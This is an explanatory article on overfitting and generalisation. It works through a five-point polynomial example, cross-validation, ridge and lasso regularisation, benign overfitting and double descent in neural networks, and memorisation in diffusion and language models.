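# Overfitting, and why patterns in pooled data can fail individual cases

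## What overfitting is, and how it is detected and reduced

A statistical model, or a machine-learning system such as a neural network, extracts patterns from past cases and uses them to predict new ones. Some of these patterns hold more widely, but others are accidents of the particular cases collected. A model overfits when it fits so many of these accidents that it describes the data it was built from very well but predicts new data badly. This can happen whenever someone generalises from a limited sample, whether the subject is the weather, the effect of a drug or the next word in a text.

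Training data are the cases an analyst fits a model to. Held-out data are cases the analyst leaves out of the fitting and later uses to measure how well the model predicts. A model generalises when it predicts well on cases that were not in the training data. It overfits when it fits accidental features of the training data and therefore predicts new cases less accurately. It underfits when it is too simple to capture a real pattern and therefore does badly on both the training data and new cases.

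Nearly every model does somewhat better on its training data than on new data, because it was fitted to make the training error small, so that gap alone is only weak evidence of overfitting. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning* (James et al., 2021), a widely used textbook, reserves the word for cases where a less flexible model would have predicted better. A more flexible model can take a wider range of shapes. For example, a polynomial with many terms can bend several times, while a straight line can only shift and tilt. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, more loosely treats a large difference between training error and error on unseen data as the sign of overfitting. The stricter definition is more useful because a model with a large gap may still be the best one available, and only a comparison with a simpler model can show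 whether it is.

### Five points and a curve that fits them perfectly

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x. An analyst who does not know this measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with an instrument that reads alternately one unit too high and one unit too low. The readings are 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5, and these five pairs are the analyst's only data.

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which means choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Among straight lines the winner is y = x + 0.2. It misses each point by 0.8 or 1.2, and its mean squared error on the training data is 0.96. A polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, one for each point, and so it can pass through all of them:

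y = (2/3)x⁴ − (16/3)x³ + (40/3)x² − (29/3)x + 1

Its training error is 0. For comparison, a model with no slope would predict 2.2, the average of the five readings, for every x.

| Model | Mean squared training error | Prediction at x = 0.5 (truth 0.5) | Prediction at x = 5 (truth 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the average | 2.96 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Best straight line | 0.96 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | −1.125 | 36 |

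The flat line underfits, and the polynomial overfits. The difference between the polynomial and the truth is a curve that equals the noise, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, at the five measured points. To swing that quickly, the curve needs large terms of opposite sign. These terms nearly cancel between x = 0 and x = 4 but no longer do at x = 5, where the error is 31. *Overfitting*, a chapter in an artificial intelligence textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, notes that higher-degree polynomials generally make more extreme predictions beyond the data.

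The straight line has also fitted a little noise, which gives it an intercept of 0.2 instead of 0. Its mean squared error on these five readings is 0.96, while that of the true relation, y = x, is exactly 1. Ranking the three candidates by training error therefore puts them in exactly the wrong order, with the polynomial first, the fitted line second and the true relation last.

### London's temperatures in 2000

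The same thing happens with real measurements. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, used the date to predict London's mean temperature on each day of 2000. They drew random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials of increasing degree to each sample by least squares. For each degree, they recorded the average error on the sample and the average error in predicting observations outside it.

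Each increase in degree reduced the error on the samples. The error on new observations fell until degree 4 and then rose. A low-degree curve cannot follow the warming and cooling of a year, while a degree-12 curve can bend towards a warm week that happened to be in the sample. This U-shape is the standard picture of underfitting at low degrees and overfitting at high ones. Some very large neural networks are a known exception, because they fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well.

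The best degree, 4, depends on the sample size of 30 days as much as on the London data. With more days, there could be enough data to estimate a more flexible curve's extra coefficients reliably. The new observations also came from the same year as the old ones, so the experiment tested how well a curve fills in the missing days of 2000, not how well it would forecast 2001.

Researchers have often ignored the distinction between fitting and predicting. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 2000 estimate by Roberts and Pashler that, in psychology alone, thousands of articles offered a good fit as their only evidence for a model.

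### Bias, variance and irreducible error

Why should there be a best degree at all? Statisticians answer with an equation that splits the prediction error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

"Expected" means averaged over many imagined repetitions of the same process: collecting a new training sample of the same size, fitting the same kind of model to it and predicting the same new case. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of these predictions. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Irreducible error is what remains even for the best possible model using the available information, because the new observation contains noise or depends on something nobody recorded. The bias term is squared, so errors in either direction increase the expected error. None of the three terms can be negative, so no model's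 expected error can be lower than the irreducible error.

We can do an exact calculation for the five-point example. Suppose someone repeats the five measurements many times, with independent noise of variance 1 on each reading, and predicts a new noisy reading at x = 5.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Irreducible error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the average | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 10.2 |
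| Straight line | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 251 | 1 | 252 |

At x = 5, where the true value is 5, the flat line predicts 2 on average, a bias of 3, but its predictions vary little from sample to sample. The fourth-degree polynomial has no bias because it can represent y = x by setting the higher coefficients to zero, so its predictions at x = 5 average exactly 5. But they vary widely, because each is a weighted sum of the five readings, with weights 1, −5, 10, −10 and 5. An error of one unit in the reading at x = 3 therefore shifts the prediction by ten units. For the straight line, the largest such weight is 0.8. The difference is smaller nearer the data. At x = 0.5, the expected errors are about 1.4 for the straight line and 2.6 for the polynomial.

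As a model becomes more flexible, its bias usually falls and its variance rises. At first the bias falls faster, but once little bias is left, extra flexibility adds mostly variance. Where this happens depends on the true relation and the amount of data. James and colleagues simulated three cases, in which the true relation was moderately curved, almost straight and strongly curved, and the best level of flexibility differed considerably among them. In the almost straight case, a plain linear fit was hard to beat.

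A model with the wrong form can predict better than one with the right form. Gigerenzer and Brighton built a fictional town whose temperatures followed a known third-degree curve and fitted polynomials to samples of 30 noisy observations. Degree 3 predicted best, but degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though a degree-2 polynomial cannot represent the true curve and a degree-10 polynomial can. With only 30 observations, estimating seven superfluous coefficients added more error than leaving out a real one. Gigerenzer and Brighton use this reasoning to defend simple rules of human judgement.

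Analysts can compute the three terms separately only in simulations, because the calculation requires the true relation and unlimited samples. With one dataset, an analyst can estimate only the sum of the terms, and doing so requires cases the model has not used.

### Splitting the data

The simplest arrangement divides the cases at random into training, validation and test sets. The analyst fits every candidate model to the training set, then uses the validation set to compare the models and make all the choices that fitting leaves open, such as the degree of a polynomial. Once those choices are final, the analyst runs the chosen model on the test set and reports its error. *Train, Validation, and Test Sets*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives 60, 20 and 20 per cent as a common starting point. For ten million cases it suggests 98, 1 and 1, since one per cent is still a hundred thousand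 cases.

Two held-out sets are necessary because choosing between models is itself a kind of fitting. If twenty models are equally good, the one with the best validation score was the luckiest on those particular cases, and its score overstates how good it is. The test set gives an unbiased estimate only if it has not influenced any decision about the model. Insper's teaching page *Train/Val/Test Split* limits its use to "exactly once". An analyst who changes the model after seeing the test result has begun to tune on the test set. People break this rule easily, often without noticing, because one look and one small improvement are enough.

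When data are scarce, a single split also leaves less data for fitting, and its result depends partly on which cases fall in each part. James and colleagues show this by predicting fuel economy from horsepower in a dataset of 392 cars. They fitted polynomials to 196 cars and measured the error on the other 196. A quadratic curve did much better than a straight line, and a cubic did slightly worse than the quadratic. Then they repeated the random split ten times. The quadratic did much better than the line every time, but the estimated error varied between splits, and so did the degree that did best. A model fitted to half the cars also tends to predict worse than one fitted to all of them, so the measured error probably overstates the error of a model fitted to the full dataset.

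Cross-validation reduces both problems by letting every case serve in turn as a held-out case. In the version with k parts, called k-fold cross-validation, the steps are these:

1. Divide the cases at random into k parts of about equal size.
2. Set one part aside and fit the model to the other k − 1 parts together.
3. Predict the cases in the part set aside and record the mean squared error.
4. Repeat until each part has been left out once, fitting the model afresh each time.
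5. Average the k errors.

When k equals the number of cases, each part is a single case, and the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. In the five-point example, without the reading at x = 0, the best line through the other four points is y = 1.4x − 1, which predicts −1 where the reading was 1. Repeating this for all five points gives an average squared error of 2.98 for the straight line and 4.63 for the flat line. Four points cannot determine a fourth-degree polynomial, so the nearest equivalent is the cubic through the four remaining points. Its training error is again 0 every time, but its cross-validation error is 110. An analyst with only the five readings would now correctly choose the straight line.

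Most people use five or ten parts, partly to save computing time, since leave-one-out on a large dataset may require thousands of fits. James and colleagues also give a statistical reason. Any two leave-one-out models share nearly all their training data, so the models are almost identical and their errors are strongly correlated. An average of strongly correlated errors is less stable than an average of more independent ones. Using five or ten parts leaves slightly less training data for each fit but gives a steadier estimate. Cross-validation is better at choosing among models than at estimating the chosen model's error. In the three simulated cases, where the true error was known, it sometimes put the error too high or too low but came close to finding the right flexibility every time.

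The lowest cross-validation error is a noisy estimate, and several models often have nearly the same error. As a rule of thumb for such cases, Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* recommend estimating the standard error of the result and choosing the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

Cross-validation fails when information from the left-out cases leaks into the fitting. The Stanford notes give an example with 200 people, some with cancer, and 1,000 measurements of gene activity on each. The wrong method is to find the genes most closely associated with cancer among all 200 people, and then cross-validate a model that uses only those genes. Even if none of the genes had anything to do with cancer, about 50 of the 1,000 would pass a conventional 5 per cent significance test by chance. These genes would look predictive even in the left-out parts,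 because the analyst used those parts to pick them. The remedy is to repeat the selection of genes inside step 2, using only the cases in the other k − 1 parts.

### Ridge, lasso and early stopping

Held-out data can reveal overfitting, and one response is to choose a simpler kind of model. Regularisation, which is any method that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, offers finer control. It often leaves the model's form unchanged and penalises extreme parameter values.

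Ridge regression adds a penalty to the least-squares criterion. The analyst looks for the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + L × (sum of squared coefficients)

where L is a number, zero or larger, that sets the strength of the penalty. The intercept is exempt, because it only fixes the general level of the predictions. With L = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The squared coefficients of the fourth-degree polynomial add up to about 300, and the line's single slope contributes 1. With L = 1 the polynomial scores 0 + 300 and the line 4.8 + 1. Even L = 0.02 puts the line ahead. Coefficients as large as the polynomial's are typical of curves that bend sharply to reach noisy points, which is why a penalty on size works as a penalty on overfitting.

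A penalty can also damage a model that was right. Fit a straight line to the five points with a ridge penalty, and the slope becomes

10 / (10 + L)

Without a penalty, the slope is 10/10 = 1, which happens to be the true value. With L = 10, the penalty reduces the slope to 0.5 and causes underfitting. The line becomes y = 0.5x + 1.2, its training error rises from 0.96 to 1.46, and its prediction at x = 5 falls from 5.2 to 3.7.

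Even a correctly specified line can benefit from a small penalty. The estimated slope equals the true one only in this sample, and with fresh noise it would be too steep or too shallow. Averaged over many samples, a penalty of L = 1 adds 0.07 of squared bias to the prediction at x = 5 and lowers the variance from 1.10 to 0.94, a small net gain. L = 10 lowers the variance further, to 0.43, but adds 2.25 of squared bias, which makes the prediction worse on average than with no penalty.

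The lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values. Coefficients can then become exactly zero, which removes the corresponding variables from the model. On the five points, the lasso subtracts L/20 from the unpenalized slope of 1, so the slope reaches zero at L = 20 and stays there for larger L. Ridge shrinks the slope by a proportion instead, so it is still one third at L = 20, and no finite penalty brings it to zero.

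Neither ridge regression nor the lasso is better in general. James and colleagues simulated datasets with 50 observations and 45 predictors, where ordinary least squares has very high variance. When all 45 predictors influenced the outcome, least squares predicted almost as badly as a model with no predictors. Ridge with a moderate penalty did far better, and slightly better than the lasso. When only 2 of the 45 mattered, the lasso did better than ridge. With a penalty chosen by ten-fold cross-validation, the lasso kept only those two predictors, whereas least squares gave a large coefficient to only one of them.

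Analysts usually choose L by cross-validation. They compute the cross-validation error for a range of values, then refit the model to all the training data using the value with the lowest error. It is wise to put the predictors on a common scale first, because otherwise changing a predictor's units, for example from dollars to thousands of dollars, changes how heavily the penalty falls on its coefficient and therefore changes the predictions.

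Early stopping limits training time instead of size. Many models, including neural networks, learn through a long series of small adjustments that each lower the training error a little. The error on a validation set usually falls too for a while, then levels off or begins to rise. The person training the model stops there and keeps the version with the lowest validation error. A crude method sets aside a third of the training cases, checks the error on them after every fifth pass through the rest, and stops as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check. Validation error fluctuates in practice, so practical rules let training continue longer after a rise. Poole and Mackworth describe the later stages of training as growing overconfidence, in which predictions become more extreme than the evidence warrants and the mistakes among them become larger. Because the validation set was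 used to choose when to stop, an unbiased estimate of the final error again requires a separate test set.

#### A penalty as a prior belief

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over a coefficient's plausible values, and updates it using the data. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise is also normal, the most probable coefficients after the update are the ridge coefficients. The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so suits the belief that many coefficients are zero or close to it.

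A larger L then means a narrower prior, and so a firmer belief that the coefficients are small. In the five-point example, with noise of variance 1, the prior variance is 1/L. Choosing L = 10 amounts to being 95 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that the slope lies between about −0.62 and 0.62. The true slope of 1 is more than three prior standard deviations from zero. With L = 1, the range is about −2 to 2 and a slope of 1 is well within it, which is why the mild penalty did no harm.

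This reading lets analysts set a penalty from knowledge of the subject. *To tune or not to tune* (2021), a study of ridge regression in small datasets, describes Sullivan and Greenland's method for doing this in medical risk models. These models express effects as odds ratios, the factors by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of an outcome. If an analyst is 95 per cent sure that a ratio lies between 1/4 and 4, the prior variance on the logarithmic scale is one half, which determines the penalty. Even the very permissive range from 1/16 to 16 helps to stabilise the estimates. The method is most attractive when there are few cases, because cross-validation then has little data to use. But it depends on the accuracy of the analyst's belief, and a confident wrong belief produces a poor estimate, such as the slope of 0.5 above.

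### Four reasons a pattern can fail a single case

A doctor, a teacher or a forecaster usually wants to know about one case. A pattern drawn from many cases can fail in that one for at least four reasons, including overfitting.

A pattern found in data may have been noise. Poole and Mackworth describe a website that ranks restaurants by their average rating. The top restaurants will be ones with only one or two ratings, all five stars, because a restaurant with hundreds of ratings almost never has a perfect average. The next diner at the top-ranked restaurant is likely to be disappointed. More ratings would help, and so would shrinking each restaurant's average towards the average for all restaurants, which is a form of regularisation.

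The pattern may be true only on average. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in half of all patients and does nothing for the rest, a large trial would find an average reduction of 5 points. That result is correct, and a second trial would confirm it, but no patient's blood pressure falls by 5 points. Predictive models routinely produce averages of this kind. As Duarte and colleagues point out, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome among cases with the same recorded inputs, so a model can be the best possible by that standard and still be wrong about each individual.

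The outcome may depend on things nobody measured. James and colleagues give the example of predicting a patient's risk of a severe reaction to a medicine from a blood sample. The risk may also vary with small differences in how the manufacturer made the drug, or with how the patient feels that day, and no analysis of the blood sample can recover either. This problem overlaps with the one about averages. If age separates the patients who respond to the blood-pressure drug from those who don't, and the trial recorded ages, a better analysis will find the difference, but if an enzyme nobody tested for separates them, the uncertainty is irreducible until somebody tests for it. Outsiders can seldom tell which case applies, because the size of the irreducible error is almost always unknown. Measuring everything is not a complete answer, because each new variable gives a model another way to fit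 chance patterns, and Poole and Mackworth observe that with a sufficiently detailed description, no two patients in the world would be identical.

The case may come from a different population than the training data. Duarte and colleagues discuss a classifier that tells electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Physicists train it on simulated particles because they know the right answers only in simulation, but the simulation is imperfect. The proportions of each kind of particle can also differ. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of two kinds, but one of them makes up 1 per cent of the particles in the real detector. A particle that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either kind then has a 1 per cent chance of being the rare kind, even if the simulation reproduced each kind perfectly.

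Held-out data reveal some of these reasons for failure much better than others. They expose noise well, because accidents of the training set do not recur in other cases. Individual differences behind an average and unmeasured influences both keep error high on training and held-out cases alike, so the error figure alone cannot show which is responsible. A change of population does not show up if the held-out cases come from the same source as the training data. For example, a classifier that has learned the faults of a simulation will do well on more output from that simulation. Finding such a failure requires external validation, which means testing the model on data collected elsewhere or at another time.

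Overfitting and averaging are nearly opposite errors. An overfitted model follows individual training cases too closely, as the polynomial followed every error in the five readings. An average ignores the differences between cases, so the flat line at 2.2 predicts the same value at x = 0 as at x = 4. Regularisation moves a model from overfitting towards averaging. As L grows, the ridge slope on the five points approaches zero and the prediction for every x approaches 2.2. A stronger penalty can therefore improve a model that has fitted noise, but it worsens one that already ignores differences between cases.

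## Neural networks that fit random labels

The fourth-degree polynomial fitted five noisy readings exactly and predicted badly, but large neural networks often fit their training data just as closely and still predict well. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, and its parameters are mostly the weights on the connections between these units. Many successful networks have more weights than training cases, so they have at least as much freedom to fit their data as the polynomial did.

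### The same network, trained twice

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on the correct labels, then trained them again from scratch on random ones, keeping the architecture, number of weights and training settings the same. With random labels, a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help predict that label.

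Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, where guessing gets 10 per cent right. These are the results without any regularisation:

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
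| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

All three networks also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. A larger Inception network was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. It learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels and got 0.11 per cent of the test images right, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, it got 59.8 per cent of the test images right.

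Random labels barely slowed training. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels, and they began to fit these sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

This rules out explanations based on size. Classical learning theory looks at the model class, meaning all the functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights. If the class has low capacity, which roughly means that it can fit few of the possible labellings of a dataset, then training error and test error must be close. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the ability of the class to fit random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the result was near the maximum, where the theory no longer guarantees that the two errors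 will be close. The number of parameters cannot explain the difference in test accuracy either, since it was the same in both runs of the small Inception network, yet test accuracy was 86 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of the debate, explains why the random labels also rule out the possibility that training only ever reaches a small and simple part of the class. If the network could reach only a few simple functions, its training error on the random labels would have been high.

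Regularisation improved test accuracy, but it did not explain why the networks generalised either. Random cropping and weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on the weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised accuracy from 59.8 to 77.8 per cent. But the networks predicted far better than chance without regularisation, and the ImageNet network could still learn 91 per cent of the random labels with two regularisers on.

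Comparing true with random labels shows that these networks *can* overfit completely. It does not show that fitting noise is harmless, because the true labels contained little noise. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of noise separately by randomising only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training case and still learned the real pattern, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

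### Double descent

If more parameters did nothing but add variance, the largest networks would predict worst. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a different curve, which they called double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the observation back to at least 1989. In linear regression, with n training cases and a growing number of parameters p, it goes like this:

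1. While p is below n, test error traces the same U as in the London temperatures: it falls at first, then rises as p approaches n.
2. At p = n the model can just fit every training case, and usually only one setting of the coefficients does so. It must reproduce every error in the data, however large the coefficients this takes. Test error peaks here.
3. Beyond p = n, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly. Training error no longer distinguishes between them, so the choice depends on the fitting method. If the method favours small coefficients, each new parameter can only make the smallest perfect fit smaller or leave it as it was. Test error falls again, sometimes below its first minimum.

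The fourth-degree polynomial, with five coefficients for five readings, was at the peak. For deep networks, the peak comes roughly where the network becomes large enough to fit all its training data, which may not be where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

### How a model can fit noise harmlessly

The usual choice in step 3 is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Unlike ridge regression, which accepts a worse fit in exchange for smaller coefficients, this method uses coefficient size only to choose among perfect fits. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary step-by-step training of a linear model reaches this solution without an explicit rule for choosing it, if all the coefficients start at zero.

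The five readings can show why it may do no harm. Suppose the analyst also tosses 1,000 coins at each reading and gives the model a coefficient for each coin. The tosses have nothing to do with y. Each toss is recorded as plus or minus 0.032, so the squares of the 1,000 numbers at each reading add up to 1. With the intercept and slope, the model now has 1,002 coefficients. Many settings fit the five readings exactly, and the analyst takes the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, again leaving out the intercept.

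Each reading has its own pattern of tosses, almost uncorrelated with the other four. The model can therefore make up any gap between the line and a reading by spreading it thinly over the 1,000 coin coefficients, and a gap of size r adds about r² to the sum of squares. The quantity to minimise is then

(slope)² + sum of squared gaps between the line and the readings

This is the ridge criterion with L = 1. The fitted line is about y = 0.91x + 0.38, and the coin flips account for what the line misses, so the training error is 0. For a new case at x = 5, where the true value is 5, the line predicts 4.93. The new coin flips make tiny contributions that nearly cancel, typically shifting the prediction by only about 0.07. The polynomial also had a training error of 0, but it predicted 36.

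This works only if the noise is spread across many weak variables. With 100 coins instead of 1,000, scaled the same way, the typical shift grows to about 0.2. If the 1,000 tosses are entered as plus or minus 1, they are no longer weak, and L becomes 1,000. The slope shrinks to 0.01 and the model predicts about 2.2 everywhere, because fitting the readings with the coins now takes smaller coefficients than using x.

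Polynomials can behave in the same way if their terms are scaled suitably. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fitted smooth curves with Legendre polynomials, which are smaller on average over the interval at higher degrees. A high-degree term needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution uses low degrees for the main shape and high degrees sparingly, to fit what is left. The result depended heavily on choosing the right degree below the peak, but almost any degree well beyond it worked well.

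Lavie and colleagues distinguish this benign overfitting from a tempered kind, which gets the curve roughly right but clearly loses accuracy, and from the catastrophic kind found at the peak. Which kind a deep network will show is hard to predict. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks of different sizes. For about 100 passes through the data, the largest learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to learn the wrong labels, and its test loss, a measure of prediction error, rose until about pass 7,000. After that the test loss fell again, even though the network had fitted the wrong labels well. This is double descent over training time instead of model size. The two smaller networks trained for a million passes and fitted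 the wrong labels equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time. A perfect fit to noise is therefore not enough to make overfitting benign, and an experiment with only three networks cannot show how large a network needs to be.

### Did the theory fail?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks count as simple. In 2021 Belkin, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, called explanations from classical bounds "implausible, if not outright impossible". To see why, suppose a random 10 per cent of all labels are wrong. Even an ideal classifier will then disagree with about 10 per cent of new labels. A model that fits its training set exactly has a training error of 0, so the gap between its training and test error is at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has. No theorem can therefore show that the gap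 shrinks to zero.

#### Counting the wrong thing

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) replied in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the horizontal axis was wrong. They repeated Belkin's experiments with methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves and predict each group's average. Belkin and colleagues had added leaves to a single tree until it could take no more, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Their axis counted both leaves and trees as parameters. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Adding leaves produced either the usual U-shaped error curve or a fall that levelled off, while adding trees only lowered the error. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

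Linear regression has a similar but less obvious switch. Curth and colleagues prove that when the number of variables p exceeds the number of observations n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the variables into n summary variables and fitting one coefficient for each. Extra variables improve the summaries without adding coefficients.

Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. In all the methods they studied, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. For a single new case, the effective number of parameters is the number of training cases times the sum of the squared weights. At x = 5 the fourth-degree polynomial's squared weights add up to 251, so its five coefficients count as 1,255 effective parameters. The straight line has 5.5, and the model with 1,000 coins has about 4.7, despite its 1,002 coefficients. When they plotted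 test error against this measure, averaged over the test cases, the double descent curves became U-shaped. They did not study deep networks, the most prominent case of double descent.

Wilson makes the broader claim that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly, which is the behaviour that seemed so strange in neural networks. For a formal explanation he turns to a type of bound that is decades old and ignores the number of parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

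error rate on new cases ≤ training error rate + √[(0.69K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the trained model, given its architecture. Take the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and δ = 0.05. If a trained network can be compressed to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, its error rate on new images is at most 24 points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels has to contain them, which takes about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. So description length can separate the two runs that the parameter count could not. Such bounds can be informative in practice: Wilson cites a guarantee, computed in 2022, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

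#### Conditions that were not met

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical theory consists of theorems, which an experiment cannot refute. The theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error if the model class is simple, or if the method gives up some fit for simplicity. Networks that perfectly fit noisy data meet neither condition. They may still generalise, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Classical theory also never rested on counting parameters. For example, the curves y = sin(ax) have a single parameter, a, yet form a class of unlimited capacity.

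They are not satisfied with Wilson's kind of explanation either. The length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible. That is an assumption about the data, and calling it a preference for simplicity does not justify it. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a solution that is simpler, as measured by its norm, can predict worse. When they preprocessed the handwritten digits before fitting a minimum-norm model, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

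No side disputes the experiments, and all now reject the raw parameter count as a measure of complexity. Researchers still don't know why training on photographs tends to produce compressible networks. A compression bound can give an upper limit on a trained network's expected error on new data, but it doesn't explain why training made the network compressible.

### Image generators that copy their training data

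Overfitting is not benign in the same way for diffusion models, which generate images, even though they are trained by minimising a squared error, as in regression. To train one, engineers add random noise to images and have a network estimate the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that benign overfitting cannot occur in these models in most practical settings, whatever the architecture. A diffusion model can fit its training images closely at low noise and also do well on new ones only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. With 20 dimensions, halving the lowest noise level in their bound multiplies the minimum number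 of images by about a thousand.

The difficulty appears even with a training set of two numbers, −1 and +1, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to an unknown value and gets 0.5. Given the true distribution, the best estimate of the original value is 0.46. But for a network scored only on the two training values, the best answer is 1.00, because +1 is the only training value that could plausibly have produced 0.5. The network's rule has a lower training error than the correct one, and training on more noisy copies of the same two values only makes the network learn it more precisely. A generator that follows this rule always produces −1 or +1, and one trained on photographs in the same way produces copies of its training photographs.

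Memorising does more damage in an image generator than in a classifier. A classifier may still recognise other frogs after memorising one mislabelled frog, but if a generator has memorised its training images, it cannot produce anything new and may also reproduce private ones.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small greyscale images of faces, using a fixed number, m, of noisy versions of each image. They also solved a simplified model mathematically. In that model, the error on new images began to rise once the number of parameters was comparable to the number of images, n, and peaked when the number of parameters was near n times m. The error then fell again but levelled off above its first minimum. The variance part of the error fell after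 the peak, as it does in regression, but the bias part kept growing because the network was approaching the copying rule.

Farghly and colleagues report a U-shaped curve with no second fall. The two results are compatible because Farghly and colleagues average over all possible noise, as if m were infinite, so their curve never reaches the peak. Real diffusion models are trained on each image with about 2,000 different noise samples, so they too are on the rising part of the curve, before any peak.

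Large diffusion models nevertheless work well, because engineers stop training them early. In experiments by Urfin and colleagues, large networks with early stopping outperformed networks of every size trained without it. As Farghly and colleagues widened a network that they trained fully on a subset of CIFAR-10, its output went from poor images to good new ones and then to exact copies of training images. Regularisation improved the accuracy of Zhang's classifiers by some percentage points, but in a large diffusion model it can determine whether the model generates new images or copies its training data.

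### How much language models memorise

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. If it predicts a passage correctly, it may have stored the passage or learned enough about language to work it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to separate the two. Text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to encode. They measure memorisation as the number of bits a trained model saves beyond those saved by a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language.

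Random text has no general patterns to learn, so any information a model stores about it is memorised. Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so each sequence contains 704. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The random labels for CIFAR-10 amount to just a tenth of a bit per parameter of the small Inception network. Inception is a different kind of network, but this low figure suggests why it could learn the labels so easily.

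The capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter does not apply to every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for much smaller networks trained to match random inputs with random answers. That figure is the amount the networks stored in the tests, not the most they could store. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on a different method.

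Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text. Models trained on small datasets mostly memorised them. Test loss was highest when the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, and it fell quickly with larger datasets. This is double descent, with the dataset growing instead of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage has to store what passages have in common, and so begins to generalise. That may be right for language models, but generalisation cannot always require a lack of capacity. Zhang's classifiers could memorise every label, since they had fitted random ones, and they still generalised when trained on true labels.

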